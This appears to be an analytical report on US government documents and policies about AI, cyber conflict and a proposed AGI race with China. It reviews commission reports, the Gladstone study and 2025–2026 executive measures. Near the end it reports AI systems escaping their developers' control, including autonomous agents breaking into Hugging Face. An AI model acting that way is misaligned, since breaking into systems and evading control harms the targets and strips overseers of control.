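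The Pentagon also described its goals in the preface: "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China." It wanted enough strength to stop any country from dominating the region, and more talks between the two militaries. A lead that let the United States switch off China's command systems would go well beyond these goals. Congress can't infer from this report that the Pentagon considered such a lead necessary, although official statements of peaceful intent are partly diplomacy and Beijing may not believe them.

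The Congressional Research Service is the most cautious of the bodies that advise Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), Kelley Sayler expected AI to be a key technology in military cyber operations. Her main example was the Pentagon's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and repaired software flaws in seconds instead of the usual months. The contest was much easier than attacking a defended military network, but it shows that automation can speed up repair as well as attack.

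Sayler then set out three views of how AI might affect combat. It could change little, bring gradual improvement, or revolutionize warfare. She did not choose among them, and her agency makes no policy recommendations. Her paper is too old to be much use on current models, but it meets the Directive 203 standard that analysts consider alternatives. Congress received it four years before the US-China Commission recommended a race without discussing alternatives.

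### The Gladstone study

*Defense in Depth*, a commissioned study published in March 2024, took AI-enabled cyber attack as seriously as any supporter of an AI race but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The State Department hired Gladstone AI, then a four-person company that briefed officials on AI, to study the security risks of advanced systems. The study carries a notice that it does not represent the government's views. Mark Beall, one of its authors, later testified at the Select Committee's "Algorithms and Authoritarians" hearing.

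The report warns of two main dangers, that people could use advanced AI as a weapon and that its developers could lose control of it. It illustrates the first with a hypothetical in which someone types an order to crash the North American electric grid with an untraceable cyber attack, and the system carries it out with catastrophic success. This is an extreme version of the cyber threat claim, but it does not depend on which country has the best AI, because the person typing could be a terrorist with a stolen American model.

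Gladstone recommended that a new federal agency license the training of models above a certain level of computing power, and suggested that the government consider making it a crime to publish the inner workings of very powerful models. It also recommended tighter controls on chips and, eventually, international rules. The US-China Commission wanted the United States to reach advanced AI sooner, whereas Gladstone thought that more powerful systems would increase the danger until developers could secure and control them.

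Supporters of a race reasonably reply that American licensing rules don't bind Chinese laboratories. If Washington slowed its companies and Beijing didn't, the less cautious country might pull ahead. Gladstone's answer was to limit China's supply of chips while negotiating. That makes sense only if the controls work, and the Select Committee's account a year later of smuggling through Singapore shows how hard they are to enforce.

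Gladstone's evidence came largely from interviews with more than 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and employees of the leading AI companies. Some employees said that security at their laboratories was poor, a concern that a company would be unlikely to publish. But many of the sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how typical they were. Worried people may also have been more willing to talk.

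According to CNN, some technical staff interviewed for the study put the chance that AI would cause "global and irreversible" harm during 2024 at between 4% and 20%, and the study described these estimates as informal and probably biased. No such disaster happened, but that is only weak evidence that the estimates were too high, because even a 20% risk would have left an 80% chance of a safe year.

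The best-known criticism came from Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limits on training, at least without an outside shock. He was right about the following two years, but his objection doesn't show that the limits were a bad idea. The more important weakness is that Gladstone had no test results showing that a model could come close to crashing a power grid. The US-China Commission also had no test results for AGI, and it proposed a far more expensive program.

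### The documents compared

In the table, "strongest claim" means the strongest one about AI and cyber conflict in particular.

| Document | Strongest claim | Main sources | Stated uncertainty | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | Advantage, implied | Private briefings and nine forums | Acknowledged for AGI, not for cyber | $32 billion a year for non-defense AI; more AI in US cyber capabilities |
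| House task force, December 2024 | Threat | Almost a year of consultations | No likelihood for cyber | Secure federal systems; oversee autonomous weapons |
| DeepSeek report, April 2025 | Threat; a "decisive advantage" not tied to cyber | News stories, corporate records, AI companies | "Highly likely" for copying; only "may" for decisive advantage | Export controls; monitor China's progress toward AGI; plan for surprises |
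| Threat assessment, 2025 | Threat | Unpublished intelligence | "Almost certainly" for China's AI strategy; "likely" for PLA plans | None |
| Threat assessment and Gabbard statement, 2026 | Threat; first-mover advantage not tied to cyber | Unpublished intelligence; one incident | "Likely" for faster cyber threats; none for first-mover advantage | None |
| Pentagon report, December 2025 | Threat; Chinese investment in AI for cyber operations | Defense Department analysis | No likelihood for that investment | Deterrence and military talks |
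| Congressional Research Service, 2020 | Advantage | Public documents and a 2016 contest | Three competing views of AI in combat | None |
| Gladstone study, March 2024 | Threat, in an extreme form | More than 200 interviews | Informal estimates of disaster, 4–20% | License large training runs; control chips; seek international rules |

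## What became of the recommendation

In the two years after November 2024, the US-China Commission published two more annual reports, Congress told the Pentagon to study AGI, and President Trump compared a new AI program to the Manhattan Project. None of these steps created a program to acquire AGI. Some resemble parts of the commission's proposal, but that is weak evidence that the commission influenced them, because many people in Washington already wanted to win an AI race.

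### The commission's 2025 report

All 12 commissioners approved USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), which has 28 recommendations. They again marked ten as the most important. Nine of those are public, and none proposes an AGI program, the top recommendation in 2024. The tenth is in a classified annex and concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", so it might repeat the AGI proposal, revise it, or deal with something else.

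This doesn't show that the commissioners changed their minds. They choose new subjects each year, and none of their six hearings in 2025 had AI in its title. Jacob Helberg had left the commission by then, but Michael Kuiken was still a member. The 2024 proposal is still online in USCC's *Recommendations*.

In 2025, the commissioners reused much of the argument for racing to AGI, this time for quantum technology. They asked Congress to set a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, focused on cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. They warned that being first "could yield irreversible strategic consequences" because so many systems rely on public-key encryption, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. They added that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy and gain a "likely persistent advantage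 in intelligence and targeting".

This is a much stronger cyber claim than anything in the AGI recommendation. A country that could read its rival's messages and forge its digital signatures would have a large cyber advantage, perhaps approaching dominance if the rival had not prepared. But that advantage would come from quantum computers, and the commissioners didn't explain how a lead in AI would give anyone control of encryption. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) described the proposal as an initiative to stay ahead in both fields, though the specific actions proposed all concern quantum technology.

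One of the actions the commissioners wanted was funding for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This also limits the first-mover advantage, because if a country converts its networks before anyone builds a code-breaking quantum computer, the first owner of one can read mainly old messages it has already stolen and stored.

The commissioners wrote that they presumed China was racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and was probably hiding its best work, much as Kuiken had assumed about AGI. They did not explain what would follow if this presumption was wrong.

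The report's introduction calls Volt Typhoon's intrusions an "operational rehearsal for coercion" and mentions Chinese cyber attacks on telecommunications networks in dozens of countries, but doesn't link either to AI. It also warns that AI and quantum computing could accelerate China's military and intelligence capabilities, but gives no example from cyber conflict. The text was current as of October 10, 2025, before Anthropic published its account of the GTG-1002 campaign.

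The commissioners wanted foreign customers to rent the most advanced American chips through the cloud instead of buying them. Cloud providers would have to check their customers' identities and report suspected military or espionage use. Renting out chips would let American companies see some of what their customers were doing, though less than Anthropic could see of the attackers who used its model in that campaign.

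### The 2026 report

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper published in March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts but takes a very different view of competition. It argues that because open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI, Chinese manufacturers can adopt them widely and collect valuable industrial data even without the best chips. If this is right, the United States could reach AGI first and still fall behind in manufacturing. The paper thus gives Congress a reason to worry about how widely American industry uses AI, and a crash program to build AGI would not necessarily increase that use.

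The commissioners also visited China, but could not arrange many of the meetings they wanted, including with some of the leading technology companies. Kuiken called this "itself a data point" in a USCC press release. It is weak evidence about AGI, because a company with a secret project would turn the commissioners away, but so might any company that disliked their recommendations for restricting Chinese technology.

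The commission released its 2026 report on November 18. The table of contents on the USCC website lists Chapter 8 as covering AI "from Wafer to Weights", meaning from chips to finished models. The AI and chip recommendations that Radio Free Asia described are about screening and export controls. One would require independent security evaluations and time-limited authorizations for Chinese open-weight models in designated uses involving critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data. Another would make companies that export advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Radio Free Asia mentioned no AGI program, but its summary covers only some of the 30 recommendations, so the commissioners may not have dropped the idea.

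The proposal to screen Chinese models rests on a claim about a cyber threat. If a water company used an insecure model to help run its pumps, an attacker might exploit the model to get into the system, whichever country led in AI.

Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* quotes a passage from the 705-page report in which the commissioners accuse China of "cyber operations targeting U.S. critical infrastructure" and "AI-enhanced influence campaigns". They link AI to the propaganda and not to the hacking, as they had in 2024.

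UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC story, reports the commission's finding that the PLA was actively seeking Nvidia's best chips for military AI, but that a significant gap in computing power remained, mainly because of American export restrictions. This is good evidence that China wants AI for its armed forces. It also suggests that these restrictions were already preserving much of the American lead, which leaves less for a national program to add. Chinese companies were getting around the restrictions by using Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in Malaysia and other countries, and the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this.

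### What Congress did

Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the secretary of defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI, assess adversaries' progress, and propose policies for adopting and controlling very advanced systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

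Congress told the Pentagon to answer questions that the US-China Commission had left open, including how close China is to AGI and what AGI would do for a military. This assignment is closer to the monitoring and contingency planning that the House Select Committee on China recommended in April 2025 than to a Manhattan Project. The section does not single out cyber advantage as a reason for the work, though a good study of military AGI would have to cover it.

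In a joint report in November 2026, the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee proposed that the United States build an alternative to Chinese open-weight models. They found that American companies were choosing Chinese models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that no American open model could compete at the price customers wanted. They made another cyber threat claim, warning that Chinese models might have security problems that ordinary tests would miss.

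The chairmen drew their historical comparison with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone equipment. The House intelligence committee had warned about them in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their cheap equipment, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. This comparison leads to a different policy than a comparison with the Manhattan Project does. A country worried about dependence wants a cheap, widely used alternative, but it would not share a decisive weapon it was racing to build. An American open model could be that alternative, but Chinese hackers could use it too.

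*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1, 2026, members of both parties were pressing for stricter chip controls in the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill. A scandal involving Nvidia had added to their anger over chip sales to China. Democrats had just won both chambers, and their leaders had not decided whether to create a new panel on AI. The main debates the roundup describes are about oversight and exports, not funding AGI.

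### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Its stated reason for racing is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan contains more than 90 policy actions, many meant to remove regulations, speed up data center construction and sell American AI abroad, but it does not set a goal of acquiring AGI.

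Cyber security is a substantial part of the plan, mostly as defense. The administration wanted AI tools to protect critical infrastructure, a center for sharing information about AI-related threats, and tests of whether frontier models could help with cyber attacks. These proposals resemble the AI Commission's 2021 advice, and they address a cyber threat without assuming that the leader in AI could disable a rival. A Senate Commerce subcommittee examined the plan that September in the hearing *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2025), which did not commit Congress to act.

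Four months later, on November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* (2025) describes a platform that combines federal scientific data with supercomputers at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of experiments. For example, an agent might search thousands of candidate battery materials and pick the few most worth testing in a lab.

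In the order, Trump cited faster scientific discovery, national security, energy dominance, higher productivity and a better return on public research spending, and wrote that these gains would further American "technological dominance". He did not list cyber advantage as an aim. National security could include it, but the order's priority fields are subjects such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

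*The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investor newsletter from Banyan Hill, said that the mission's purpose included pushing the country toward superintelligence. The passages it quotes from the order mention neither superintelligence nor AGI, but they do describe America as being in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI. The newsletter therefore had good grounds for calling the mission part of a race, but not for saying that superintelligence was one of its goals.

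The commission may have influenced the order. Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that commissioners regularly talk with the executive branch, and Helberg had joined the administration as a senior State Department official. But the shared analogy is poor evidence that one plan came from the other, because the Special Competitive Studies Project had made a similar proposal to Trump's transition team in January 2025, and the Energy Department, whose laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, could have thought of the comparison itself. The plans also have different goals, since the commission wanted one capability, AGI, while the Genesis Mission uses AI as a tool for many kinds of research.

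### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just machines smarter than people. On September 29, he had ordered federal agencies to use the term in official communications where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. In the same order, he told officials to propose a federal definition.

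Trump announced a task force of senior officials, although he had said he would model the force on the Space Force, a military branch with its own troops and budget. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role. It will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

Clayton's explanation comes closer to the commission's argument than anything else in these executive measures. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. He added that coming second would increase "identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Cyber attack could well be one of those risks, but he didn't name it in those remarks. He also didn't say how likely any of the risks were,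 which intelligence analysts would have to do.

The force's charter is more specific about cyber conflict. Clayton's group must review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response to them under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. These are sensible responses to a cyber threat, but neither requires American AI to advance faster.

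### Moves toward restraint

Other steps that autumn were at odds with an unrestricted race. On September 29, the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal and external reviews of their work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, his first AI czar, had supported the idea of a slowdown and told the companies they didn't need anyone's permission to begin one.

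The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. The best known began in July, when OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies are American, and a larger lead over China would not have prevented the attack. A larger lead might have made matters worse if developers had achieved it by spending less time on safety. The incident therefore supports the claim that AI poses a cyber threat, but weakens the case for building it faster.

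After a September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government also announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could reduce the danger that one country mistakes an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it would do little to limit either country's cyber weapons. The commissioners were unimpressed by the wider diplomacy. They wrote in their November report that China had continued its cyber operations while it managed relations with Washington.

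Trump didn't treat the accord or the dialogue as the end of the race. Cybernews reported that on the day the companies signed, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. Clayton rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would keep developing the technology. Their position is consistent, since a government can talk with a rival about accidents and still try to beat it, as Washington and Moscow did for much of the Cold War.

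### Does a Manhattan-style program exist?

The table compares the four main parts of the 2024 recommendation with the nearest public measure by December 2026.

| Part | Nearest public measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for an AGI program | Genesis Mission | The order provides no new money and is for scientific research |
| Broad multiyear contracting authority | Pentagon contracts with AI companies | Purchases under existing authority |
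| DX rating for AI equipment | Emergency computing agreements in the Action Plan | Covers priority access to computing in an emergency, not AI supplies in general |
| Goal of acquiring AGI | Super Intelligence Force | Seeks leadership in AI generally |

The clearest difference is in funding. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $800 million would be 8% of $10 billion, the low end of Kuiken's estimate for an AGI program. The contracts buy AI tools for military work, such as planning and analysis, and do not put the government in charge of building AGI.

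The Action Plan's proposal on computing is the closest to the DX rating. It would have the Pentagon arrange priority access to commercial computing for use in a national emergency, such as a war. A DX rating would also apply in peacetime, and would cover equipment as well as computing time.

The stated goal could change most easily. If officials define "super intelligence" as AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task, Trump's aim of leading the world in it will sound much like the commission's goal. A definition would not by itself create a program, but supporters could use the legal term when they ask for one.

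On the public evidence, the United States has a national policy of leading in AI, a large government program for AI in science, and private companies trying to build AGI with their own money, but it does not have the program that the commission recommended. A secret program could exist, though one on the scale that Kuiken proposed would be hard to hide for long.

Clayton's report is due around February 1, 2027, if its 120-day deadline runs from Trump's announcement. The Pentagon steering committee must report by January 31. Either group could recommend an AGI program, and both can draw on classified intelligence about China that outside critics of the 2024 proposal never saw.
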